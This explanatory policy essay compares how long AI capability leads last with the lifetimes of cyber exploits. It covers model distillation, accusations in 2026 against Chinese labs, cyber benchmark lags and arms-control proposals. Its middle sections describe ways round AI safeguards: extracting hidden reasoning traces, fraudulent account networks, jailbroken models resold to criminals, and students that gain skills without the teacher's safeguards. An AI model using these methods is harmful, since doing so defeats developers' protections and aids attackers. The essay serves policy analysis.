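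Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, and it doesn't require a break-in. Westland buys access to Larkmere's model, asks it many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) notes that rivals once had to hack a company to steal this kind of technology, but can now often clone some of a model's abilities through ordinary paid access.

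| Route | What Westland gets | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | The recipe | Data, engineers, and chips to train and run a model |
| Released weights | The model | Chips to run it |
| Stolen weights | The model | A way into Larkmere's network, and chips to run the model |
| Distillation | Some of the model's abilities | Access to Larkmere's model, a model of its own to train, and chips |

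### How distillation works

The model that supplies the answers is the teacher, and the one that learns from them is the student. Suppose Larkmere also sells a model that sorts the letters arriving in DocketBox. For one letter, the teacher gives a 70 percent probability that it is a complaint, 25 percent that it is an appeal and 5 percent that it is an invoice. Westland's untrained student gives 40, 20 and 40 percent. A loss function measures how far the student is from the teacher:

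L = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ

Here pᵢ is the teacher's probability for each type of letter, and qᵢ is the student's. For this letter,

L = −(0.70 ln 0.40 + 0.25 ln 0.20 + 0.05 ln 0.40) ≈ 1.09

Training changes the student's weights slightly to reduce L, then repeats this with many other letters. L is lowest, at about 0.75, when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) popularised this method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They pointed out that the teacher's less likely answers are informative too. In the example, they tell the student that this letter looks much more like an appeal than an invoice. To give those answers more weight, they calculated the probabilities from the teacher's internal scores zᵢ with an adjustable temperature T:

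pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Raising the temperature T from 1 to 2 changes the teacher's probabilities from 70, 25 and 5 percent to about 54, 32 and 14 percent. The student uses the same temperature during training. When Hinton and colleagues knew the correct answers, they trained the student on those as well.

A language model makes a similar choice each time it produces a token, which is a word or part of a word, except that it chooses among tens of thousands of possibilities. An outsider usually can't see all these probabilities, only the text that the teacher finally produced. The student then learns to make that text more likely:

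L = −Σ ln q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the question, yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and q is the probability that the student gives that token after seeing everything before it. This is how developers ordinarily train a model on examples, with the teacher's answers in place of human ones.

The student learns less from answers alone. If Westland sees only the word "complaint", the loss for the letter is −ln 0.40, or about 0.92, and it falls toward zero as the student's probability for "complaint" approaches 1. The student never learns that the letter might have been an appeal. Westland could recover some of this information by submitting the same letter repeatedly. If the teacher samples its answers according to its probabilities, 100 requests will return about 70 complaints, 25 appeals and 5 invoices, but at 100 times the price.

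A short answer can also leave out most of the work. If Larkmere's model reads 40 parts of a program and reports only that line 212 has a flaw, the student learns little about how to find the next flaw. A reasoning trace, the text a model writes as it works through a problem, gives the student each step to imitate. This is why rivals try to get traces, and why many AI companies show customers only a summary of them.

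### How much ability passes to the student

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT were less successful than they looked. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained models with up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of imitation data. Human raters judged about 70 percent of the answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. More targeted tests showed that the models had copied ChatGPT's confident style but gained little ability on tasks that the training data didn't cover well. Imitating ChatGPT on one narrow kind of question worked better. The researchers concluded that open developers would gain more by improving their underlying models than by imitating someone else's.

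DeepSeek got much better results two years later with full reasoning traces. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that R1 had produced and DeepSeek had filtered for quality. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6 percent on a hard American mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8 percent. When DeepSeek instead trained the same underlying model through extensive trial and error, without R1's examples, the model scored 47.0 percent.

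DeepSeek owned the teacher model, so it had every reasoning trace and could discard bad ones. An outsider has neither advantage. O’Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, and that those given the exact reasoning did better than those given summaries. Hiding traces therefore limits what a rival can learn, but probably less than it seems, because a rival can train another model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from an answer and a summary.

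The student's developer also needs its own resources. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) says that the student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the developer can obtain and how much computing power the developer has for training. The paper is from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the largest American AI companies.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own research, distillation could help a student model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the questions put to the teacher had little to do with either, because better reasoning helps with nearly everything. The report gives no figures for this. If it is right, Larkmere can't prevent others from copying its model's hacking ability just by having the model refuse questions about hacking. A student can also learn the teacher's skills without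 its safeguards.

### The accusations of 2026

All three leading American developers reported distillation campaigns in February 2026. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed designed to copy its Gemini model's reasoning in other languages. Google Threat Intelligence Group attributed such attempts to private companies and researchers around the world and had seen no state hacking groups attack its models directly. The same day, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was using disguised methods to collect output from OpenAI's models, according to a memo described in the Taipei Times (2026).

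Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges (each a question and its answer) with Anthropic's Claude models. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of them. While this was going on, Anthropic released a new model, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

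The numbers were much higher by September, when Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs and gave counts for five. Daily averages make the periods easier to compare.

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, at least | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
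| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Lawfare reported that Anthropic had earlier counted 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. The two counts can both be right. If the earlier one was complete, Alibaba made at least 122 million exchanges in the last eight weeks of the later period, or about 2.2 million a day. That is below the peak of nearly 3 million a day that Anthropic reports. Anthropic may also have traced more accounts to Alibaba between the two counts.

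Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's replies, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. One Moonshot user, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, unknowingly sent surveillance data to Anthropic this way.

US agencies accused six Chinese companies of model distillation in an advisory on 8 September, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). At the end of the month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation that began in early July and extracted reasoning that OpenAI normally hides. OpenAI said people associated with Moonshot were behind part of the operation, but it offered no hard evidence for this, according to Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption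 bypass used in distillation attack* (2026).

Alibaba had not responded to questions about the June accusation from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, instead quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, another lab on Anthropic's September list. Tian called distillation a standard industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that the Chinese government threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to restrict Chinese models.

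Tian is right that distillation is standard, and Anthropic agrees that developers routinely distil their own models. The dispute is about permission and fraud. Anthropic says it identified the labs from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. Anthropic also competes with the labs it accuses and supports the export controls that keep advanced chips from them. But OpenAI separately accused two of the same labs, so Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the campaigns.

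How much the labs gained is less certain. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that when American officials said Moonshot had distilled its Kimi K3 model, researchers replied that there was no evidence, and some pointed to the model's own technical innovations. Anthropic's September figures are evidence that Moonshot collected a lot of material, but they don't show how much that material contributed to K3. Alibaba's total number of exchanges is nearly 190 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its small student models, though many of the exchanges may have been useless for training. ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, reports that a White House memo made the more cautious claim that distilled products can appear comparable on select benchmarks, which would also have been true of the ChatGPT imitations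 of 2023.

Zhipu's GLM-5.3 shows how hard it is to separate the effects of distillation from those of a lab's own work. According to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026), Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking. Yet Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which aren't open to the public. Zhipu had tried to copy the hacking abilities of Fable, Anthropic's best public model, but gave up because of its safeguards. It then turned to another American company's top model, and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Either the other company's model was nearly as good a teacher as Mythos would have been, or Zhipu's own work explains much of GLM-5.3's hacking ability.

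### How far a developer can prevent it

Banning accounts slows a campaign but rarely ends it. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Resellers run these accounts in bulk, and Anthropic found one network with more than 20,000 at once. A lab can also get transcripts without contacting the developer. SenseTime bought them from data vendors, who had got them from apps and services that people used to reach Claude. Martindale describes such purchases as harder to stop than direct attacks.

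Developers have done better at protecting reasoning traces. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a combination of model training, detection and enforcement. In OpenAI's internal test, O'Shei reports, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. At the lower rate, a million attempts would yield 2,000 traces. But a real attacker may have methods that OpenAI didn't test. One lab sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. O'Shei also objects that customers need the traces to notice when an AI agent is going wrong.

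Google says that some of its defences make the student model perform worse. This might be more useful than a ban, because the rival may not notice until it has paid for the training. Giving access only to selected organisations, as Anthropic has done with Mythos, is more reliable, but Larkmere would then lose most of its customers, and many of the defenders who could use its model to fix their software would lose access.

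Zhipu's search for weaker safeguards also suggests that a careful developer can't contain a capability alone. If Larkmere and two competitors have models of similar ability, Westland only has to find the easiest one to copy.

### Exploits also spread, and access to AI can expire

Exploits, like model weights, are computer files that can be copied, and some spread widely, as EternalBlue did after the Shadow Brokers leak. But spreading tends to shorten an exploit's useful life, because each new holder makes it more likely that someone will use it carelessly and that the vendor will learn of the flaw and fix it for everyone. If 1,000 groups download a released model, it works as well for each of them as it would for one.

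An exploit is a product, while a model can make products, so it may be fairer to compare Larkmere's model with Westland's exploit developers. They don't lose their skills when Norwell releases a patch, so AI isn't unusual in lasting longer than the exploits it produces. But a model puts some of the same skill into a form that people can copy, whereas Westland took years to train its developers and Eastland can't copy them in an afternoon.

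Some things that people call AI capabilities do expire. A jailbreak gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. If the model runs on Larkmere's servers, Larkmere can block the jailbreak for every user at once, without waiting for them to install a patch. Larkmere can also close a user's account. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes Xanthorox, a service for criminals that its sellers advertised as an independent model but that relied partly on jailbroken commercial ones. Its customers could lose much of what they had paid for whenever the companies behind those models cut off its access.

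Westland would therefore keep losing and replacing accounts and jailbreaks, much as it does with exploits. A model on Westland's own computers wouldn't need this constant replacement. If Larkmere closes every Westland account in June, a student model that finished training in May loses none of its capabilities. Larkmere also can't fix a jailbreak in a copy of its weights on Westland's machines.

### Chips and shrinking numbers of targets

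Weights are of little use without chips to run them. Westland would need at least nine chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold R1's weights, unless it compressed them. An operation with hundreds of AI agents would need many more. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips, so restricting chip sales slows distillation too.

A shortage of chips limits how much Westland can do with a model, but it can still use the model if it buys or rents more chips later. Distillation also reduces the number of chips it needs. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model takes up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on one of those chips. Its score of 72.6 percent on the mathematics test doesn't mean it matches R1 at everything.

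A hacking model can also become less useful as its targets are patched. If Norwell runs Larkmere's model on DocketBox and fixes everything it finds, Westland's stolen copy of the model will find nothing new in the patched version. The copy is then almost as useless against DocketBox as an exploit for a patched flaw. Publicity can lead to this, because vendors who hear what the model can do have a reason to search their own code. Revealing an AI capability can therefore make it less useful to its owner.

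But the model's loss of value is less permanent than an exploit's. If Norwell's next version adds new flaws and Westland searches it first, the model should find many of them, whereas the old exploit still won't work. The model can also help Westland attack ministries that haven't installed the patches and smaller vendors that never search their code. More secure software doesn't make the model less useful for other work, such as translating documents Westland has already stolen.

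## How long a lead in AI lasts compared with a lead in cyber

Suppose Larkmere's model finds 80 flaws in DocketBox in January, when Westland's best model finds 30. By August, Westland has a model that also finds 80. Larkmere's model can still do everything it could in January, but it no longer gives Eastland an advantage. This decay is relative because it depends on what a rival has. An exploit's decay is absolute because once the ministry installs the patch, the exploit fails there no matter what anyone else has.

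Exploits can suffer relative decay too. If a third country's spies find the DocketBox flaw and keep it secret, Westland's exploit works as well as before, but Westland no longer has exclusive access. A model's long life therefore doesn't determine how long a state benefits from having the best one. That depends on the frontier lead, the time between the most capable developer reaching a level of ability and a rival reaching it.

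### How to measure the lead

The usual way to measure a lead in AI is to take a rival's new model, find the first leading model that scored as well on the same test, and count the time between their releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu), scored 51 in June 2026, 3.4 months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached that level.

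By then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 60. The 3.4 months measure how much earlier the leaders had reached the level Z.ai was at in June. Z.ai might need much longer than that to reach Fable 5's level, especially if the leaders had recently sped up.

One test can favour one model, so researchers also combine several. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses a cyber index built from about fifteen benchmarks, or standard tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimates models' abilities statistically from their results on many tasks. On the scale in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 91 percent.

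Estimates of how long an AI lead lasts can vary greatly with the test used. DeepSeek released its V4 Pro model in April 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares it with earlier models on short hacking tasks and on a long simulated attack. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* gives another estimate of the lag, eight months.

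| Test of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Source | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | yaroslavvb | 2.2 |
| Short hacking tasks | AISI | 5 |
| Long simulated attack | AISI | More than 7 |
| CAISI's overall assessment | Digital Watch | 8 |

### The latest figures

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind in general ability on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Ergo is American, so the lag for open-weight models isn't always China's lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

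The lag on cyber tests is longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. CAISI found that GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, had cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. AISI put the cyber lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

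A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. Epoch AI measured the four-month general lag as 8 points on its index. It calculated that the frontier had advanced by an average of 14 points a year since late 2024. At that speed, 8 points would take nearly seven months, so the leaders had probably been improving faster than that average.

### What could bias these figures

Developers can tune models to well-known tests, or their answers can get into the training data. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are 4 to 6 months behind on public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, yet CAISI found the model significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test.

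Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). But when government testers ran it on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, it scored 32 percent, below Opus 4.8's 38 percent.

Tests that have become too easy make a lead look smaller than it is. On one mathematics test, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5 percent, but Mythos Preview did more than twice as well on ExploitBench.

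Unreleased models are harder to correct for. If Larkmere uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and Westland's developers release theirs immediately, a measured lag of four months is really a lag of seven. Westland could also have a secret model, which would make the true lag shorter.

Giving every model the same token limit can also mislead. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each simulated attack, which cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore run the open models for longer, but a state with ten times as many chips could also run its model for longer. In earlier AISI tests, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS.

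The government testers also switched off some safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers can't do that, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. For an attacker without special access, the open model may therefore be closer to the American models than the tests suggest, or even more useful than they are.

### How long rivals took to match Mythos Preview

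Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. IAPS reports that the first version tested finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. A newer version finished it in 6 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

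OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month. Epoch AI found that it was very close to an early version of Mythos Preview but clearly behind the version that Project Glasswing's partners received. People who disagreed about whether OpenAI had caught up within weeks were partly talking about different versions of Mythos Preview.

ExploitBench gives a clearer comparison because it was still hard enough to separate the best models. It tests models on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, and awards partial credit for each stage of an exploit. Z.ai's own scores are reproduced by EvoLink, and the other scores come from CAISI and from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

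| Model | Announced or released in 2026 | ExploitBench score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | 57.2% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | August | 54.4% | Z.ai |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came out ahead of GLM-5.3 in Z.ai's comparison, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol was available by mid-July, so another American company had roughly matched Mythos Preview on this test within about 100 days.

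GLM-5.3 came close about four months after Mythos Preview, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24.4 percent, three points above CAISI's. If Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.3 is too high by the same amount, CAISI would have measured about 51 percent.

Partial credit can also hide whether a model gets an exploit to run the attacker's own code, the last stage and the one that matters most to an attacker. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent without ever reaching that stage. UK AISI and CAISI found that the best American models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of 10 attempts and averaged 17 steps. That was a milestone for an open-weight model, but still short of even the early Mythos Preview.

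Epoch AI's index doesn't settle whether GLM-5.3 had fully caught up with Mythos Preview. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, likened the best open-weight model to the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counted back from October, that is late March or April, around when Mythos Preview appeared, but counted back from GLM-5.3's announcement, it is January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared.

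A report of 29 October listed by Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that developers had published, but not yet sent to users, into working one-click exploits. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A downloadable model therefore had some of the abilities that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview less than seven months earlier. Open-weight developers probably took four to seven months to get close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits, and perhaps longer to match it on everything.

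The lead in finding flaws may have been much shorter. GLM-5.2 came out ten weeks after Mythos Preview, and the headline of SecureWorld's *Alert* said it had matched Mythos at finding bugs. That is compatible with its poor ExploitBench score, because finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages there were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

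While others were catching up with April's model, the leading models kept improving. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mythos Preview's advantage lasted months, but American developers as a group stayed ahead by replacing it with newer models, much as a state replenishes its stock of exploits.

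### Months of lead against years of secrecy

Ablon and Bogart's average exploit lifetime of 6.9 years, or about 83 months, is 12 to 21 times as long as an AI lead of four to seven months. By that measure, an AI capability gives a shorter advantage than an exploit, even though the capability never expires.

AI bug finding narrows the gap between how long cyber and AI leads last, but may not reverse it. If a state's exploits disappeared as quickly as the crashes that AI models found in Windows, they would last about 11 months on average. Their average life would have to fall to about half a year for the two leads to last equally long.

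An exploit's lifetime also overstates how long its owner has exclusive use of it, because another spy agency might find the flaw years before it becomes public.

The advantages also differ in breadth. Westland's exploit works only on systems that run DocketBox, though perhaps for years. Larkmere's model can search for flaws in DocketBox and thousands of other programs, so Eastland could gain more from six months with the best model than from six years with one exploit.

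Defenders can use a lead too, but a few months may not be enough. Vendors' median time to fix a reported flaw and organisations' median time to fully patch an exploited one add up to roughly five months. One round of finding, fixing and patching fits within a seven-month lead but not a four-month one.

### Why the lead could grow

If AI speeds up AI research, the company with the best model may improve fastest. Suppose two companies, Larkmere and Westland, both gain 14 points a year on some index, and Westland is six months, or 7 points, behind. Larkmere then uses its model to double its rate of progress. Larkmere's lead a year later depends on whether Westland's rate also doubles when it reaches the level at which Larkmere sped up.

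| After one year | Gap in points | Months since Larkmere was at Westland's level | Months Westland needs to reach Larkmere's current level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westland never speeds up | 21 | 9 | 18 |
| Westland speeds up six months later | 14 | 6 | 6 |

If Westland never speeds up, the usual measure of the lead rises only from six months to nine, even though Westland now needs 18 months to catch up. If Westland does speed up, the lead stays at six months, but each month equals twice as many points. The gap in what the two sides can do can therefore grow while the lead in months stays the same.

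Past accelerations in AI progress haven't produced a lasting increase in the lead. Frontier progress on Epoch AI's general index has been more than twice as fast as before since reasoning models appeared in late 2024. Over roughly the same period, the lag that yaroslavvb measured fell from nearly 10 months to between 2 and 3.5 months.

Mythos Preview is a harder test, because Epoch AI placed it about seven months ahead of the existing trend in cyber ability, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. A rival that stayed four to seven months behind that trend would have needed 11 to 14 months to match it. GLM-5.3 got close on ExploitBench in about four months, helped by whatever Z.ai had learned from other companies' models. But this is only one jump, and AI may not have done much of the research behind it.

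Computing power could make the next jump harder to follow. IAPS argues that it lets a state both train better models and run them for longer on difficult targets. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, still-maturing domestic chip systems and the crackdown on distillation. Six days later, Raschka published a figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so there is no such gap on general tests yet.

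A chip shortage limits Westland's access to older abilities less than it limits how many copies of a model Westland can run. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year. If that continues, Westland will eventually be able to run something like Mythos Preview on cheap hardware, but Eastland could still run a newer model against thousands of targets at once.

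### Skilled teams

Comparing a model with a single exploit may also understate how long a lead in cyber lasts, because Westland's team keeps its skills when an exploit expires. A state with a better team could stay ahead for decades, even as each of its exploits expired.

AI may reduce that advantage by doing more of the team's work. IAPS reports that Chinese state-backed hackers used Claude in 2025 to automate 80 to 90 percent of one operation. In early 2026, a single attacker used AI against nine Mexican government organisations and compromised hundreds of internal servers in less than two months. A country without Westland's experience could copy or rent AI to do some of this work.

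But experienced teams can use the same models, and probably use them better. Calif's researchers needed their own expertise as well as Mythos Preview to get past Apple's memory defence. As long as that remains true, a rival that matches Larkmere's model within six months will still have to train people to make full use of it. The Zero Energy result suggests that human expertise may come to matter less, because the models found their way through a well-secured network without human help.

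## Why exploits are hard to count in a treaty, and what has been proposed instead

A state's skilled teams outlast its exploits, so a treaty might do better to limit the teams. Borghard and Lonergan (2018), in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, say skill may be easier to measure than weapons but doubt that states could write or enforce a limit on it, partly because governments don't control all of that skill. Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach?* says Washington and Moscow would have to cap the number of hackers joining their intelligence agencies. Sceptics think the exploits themselves are no easier to limit.

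### The sceptics' case

Before two states agree on limits, each needs a rough idea of how strong the other is. Inspectors can count warheads or weigh poison gas, but Borghard and Lonergan, then research fellows at the US Army's cyber institute at West Point, question whether anyone could count virtual weapons, which can't be destroyed and can, in theory, be regenerated continuously. Many of these weapons also work only against a particular system, so equal totals wouldn't mean equal strength. If Westland and Eastland each had 100 exploits, Westland's might reach power stations while Eastland's reached only printers.

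Nuclear weapons also changed slowly enough for rivals to notice and adjust their agreements. New cyberattack methods can appear with almost no warning, so a cyber agreement could be out of date before anyone signs it.

Monitoring would be harder still. People can write malicious software almost anywhere, so inspectors would need access to all of a government's networks. States could instead spy on each other, as they did with satellites during the Cold War, but spying on a network requires breaking into it, whereas a satellite only takes pictures. A state that caught another inside its defence ministry's computers couldn't tell whether the intruder was checking compliance or preparing an attack.

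Even after finding a violation, Eastland would have to work out who was responsible, convince the other parties and choose a proportionate response. Borghard and Lonergan add that Eastland might not have a suitable cyberattack ready. Expiry makes this more likely, since an exploit it had kept for retaliation could already have stopped working.

*Challenges for Cyber Arms Control* (Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter, 2023) compared such arguments with the views of specialists, using ten interviews from December 2021 and January 2022. The study is reprinted in Reinhold's doctoral thesis, *Towards a Peaceful Development of Cyberspace* (2023). Definitions and political will came up much more often than the other obstacles, and more than half of the experts mentioned the lack of an agreed definition of a cyberweapon. One thought that there were no such weapons and said of a supposed example, "It's just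 a script." Another said that chemical weapons usually take hundreds or thousands of tons of material to produce, whereas a cyber programme could be a single laptop.

Most of the ten experts had a background in political science, so their pessimism about technical checks carries less weight than their judgement of the politics. The interviews took place just before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which may have changed some opinions. The experts seem to have worried surprisingly little about expiry. The researchers' published list of topics for sorting the answers includes constant technological progress, but not weapons that stop working. The researchers added topics as they read the interviews, so they could have included expiry if the experts had dwelt on it.

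### What expiry adds

Borghard and Lonergan's claim that cyberweapons can't be destroyed is compatible with the evidence that exploits expire. Westland can't prove that it has destroyed its DocketBox exploit, because it may still have a copy on another computer, but Norwell's patch makes every copy, including hidden ones, useless against patched systems.

Because exploits expire, a treaty that counts them would rely on a list that goes out of date between inspections, after weeks or months depending on the loss rate. More frequent inspections would keep the list more current, but they would also put more exploits at risk, because showing an exploit to an inspector can destroy it.

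Suppose Eastland's inspector asks to see the DocketBox exploit. To confirm that it is real, the inspector has to learn which program it attacks and probably watch it work. Within a day, Eastland's transport ministry could start blocking documents with very long titles and warn Norwell. Westland would then have lost the exploit by obeying the treaty, whereas a missile still works after an inspector has looked at it.

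Neutral inspectors would reduce this risk, but they would also hold details of every member's exploits in one place, so a single leak could be far worse than the Shadow Brokers'. *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control*, a study by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, points out that inspections could also reveal weaknesses in a state's own defences.

Cryptography could partly solve this problem. Westland could give inspectors a hash of each exploit, which is a short code that is calculated from a file but doesn't reveal its contents. Once Norwell had patched the flaw, Westland could hand over the exploit with much less to lose, and the inspectors could check that it matched the hash. They would then know that this entry on the old list had been genuine, but they still wouldn't know what Westland had left off unless somebody caught it using an unlisted exploit.

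### What earlier arms control suggests

Nuclear arms control also looked hopeless at first, according to The National Interest's *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* (2018). In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control uranium from the mine onwards, because nothing less seemed able to prevent cheating. The Soviet Union refused. But in 1949 American aircraft with radiation sensors detected the first Soviet nuclear test, and in 1958 scientists from both countries concluded that a network of seismic sensors could show inspectors where to look, so they would no longer have to search a whole country.

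The first nuclear test ban treaty, signed in 1963, prohibited tests in the atmosphere, the ocean and outer space, which the parties thought they could check. It left out underground tests because American scientists feared that small explosions might go unnoticed. Better sensors later made a wider ban practical, and states agreed on one in 1996.

This history is a good reason not to call verification permanently impossible, but it doesn't help much with counting exploits. Seismic sensors can detect a nuclear explosion because it shakes the ground, and satellites could photograph missiles and bombers because they are large. A stored exploit gives off no signal. An attack often leaves evidence, though, and investigators have become better at tracing it. Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter note that a decade before their study, many people thought identifying attackers might be impossible, but investigators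 now do it regularly.

Supporters of a convention on cyber warfare concede that nobody could monitor what every state holds, so they want to limit what states do with exploits. Their proposals include bans on attacking civilian targets or on striking first, and an international body to gather evidence about who was responsible for an attack. They also point out that states banned chemical weapons even though many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses. As Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter explain, that ban combines lists of chemicals and independent inspections with a rule based on what a chemical is used for.

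A ban on certain attacks doesn't depend on how quickly exploits expire. A promise by Westland not to attack hospitals would mean the same whether it had 10 exploits or 138, and whether they were new or old. Such a ban would also avoid much of the argument over what counts as a weapon. Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter reached this conclusion too, and Pleil told Computer Weekly that "the focus must be on banning certain actions". But both arsenals would remain, and everyone who runs the affected software would still be exposed to the flaws.

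A treaty could also cover sales of exploits. The Stimson Center examines the Arms Trade Treaty, whose members report each year on the conventional arms they exported and imported the previous year. A report on last year's sales stays accurate, unlike a count of what a state holds today. But that treaty has no explicit enforcement mechanism, and Russia and India haven't joined. Sending a file is also far easier to hide than shipping tanks.

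### Disclosure as disarmament

Benincasa argues that disclosing vulnerabilities so that vendors can fix them is one of the most plausible ways for states to disarm. If Westland reports the DocketBox flaw, Eastland can install Norwell's patch and test whether it works, without having to trust Westland or search its computers. Westland can also decide to disclose the flaw without a treaty, through a process like the VEP.

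But Eastland would see only what Westland gave up, not what it kept. Benincasa also accepts that cyberattacks would continue even if every state disclosed every flaw, because attackers can trick employees, take advantage of badly configured systems or tamper with software before it reaches the target.

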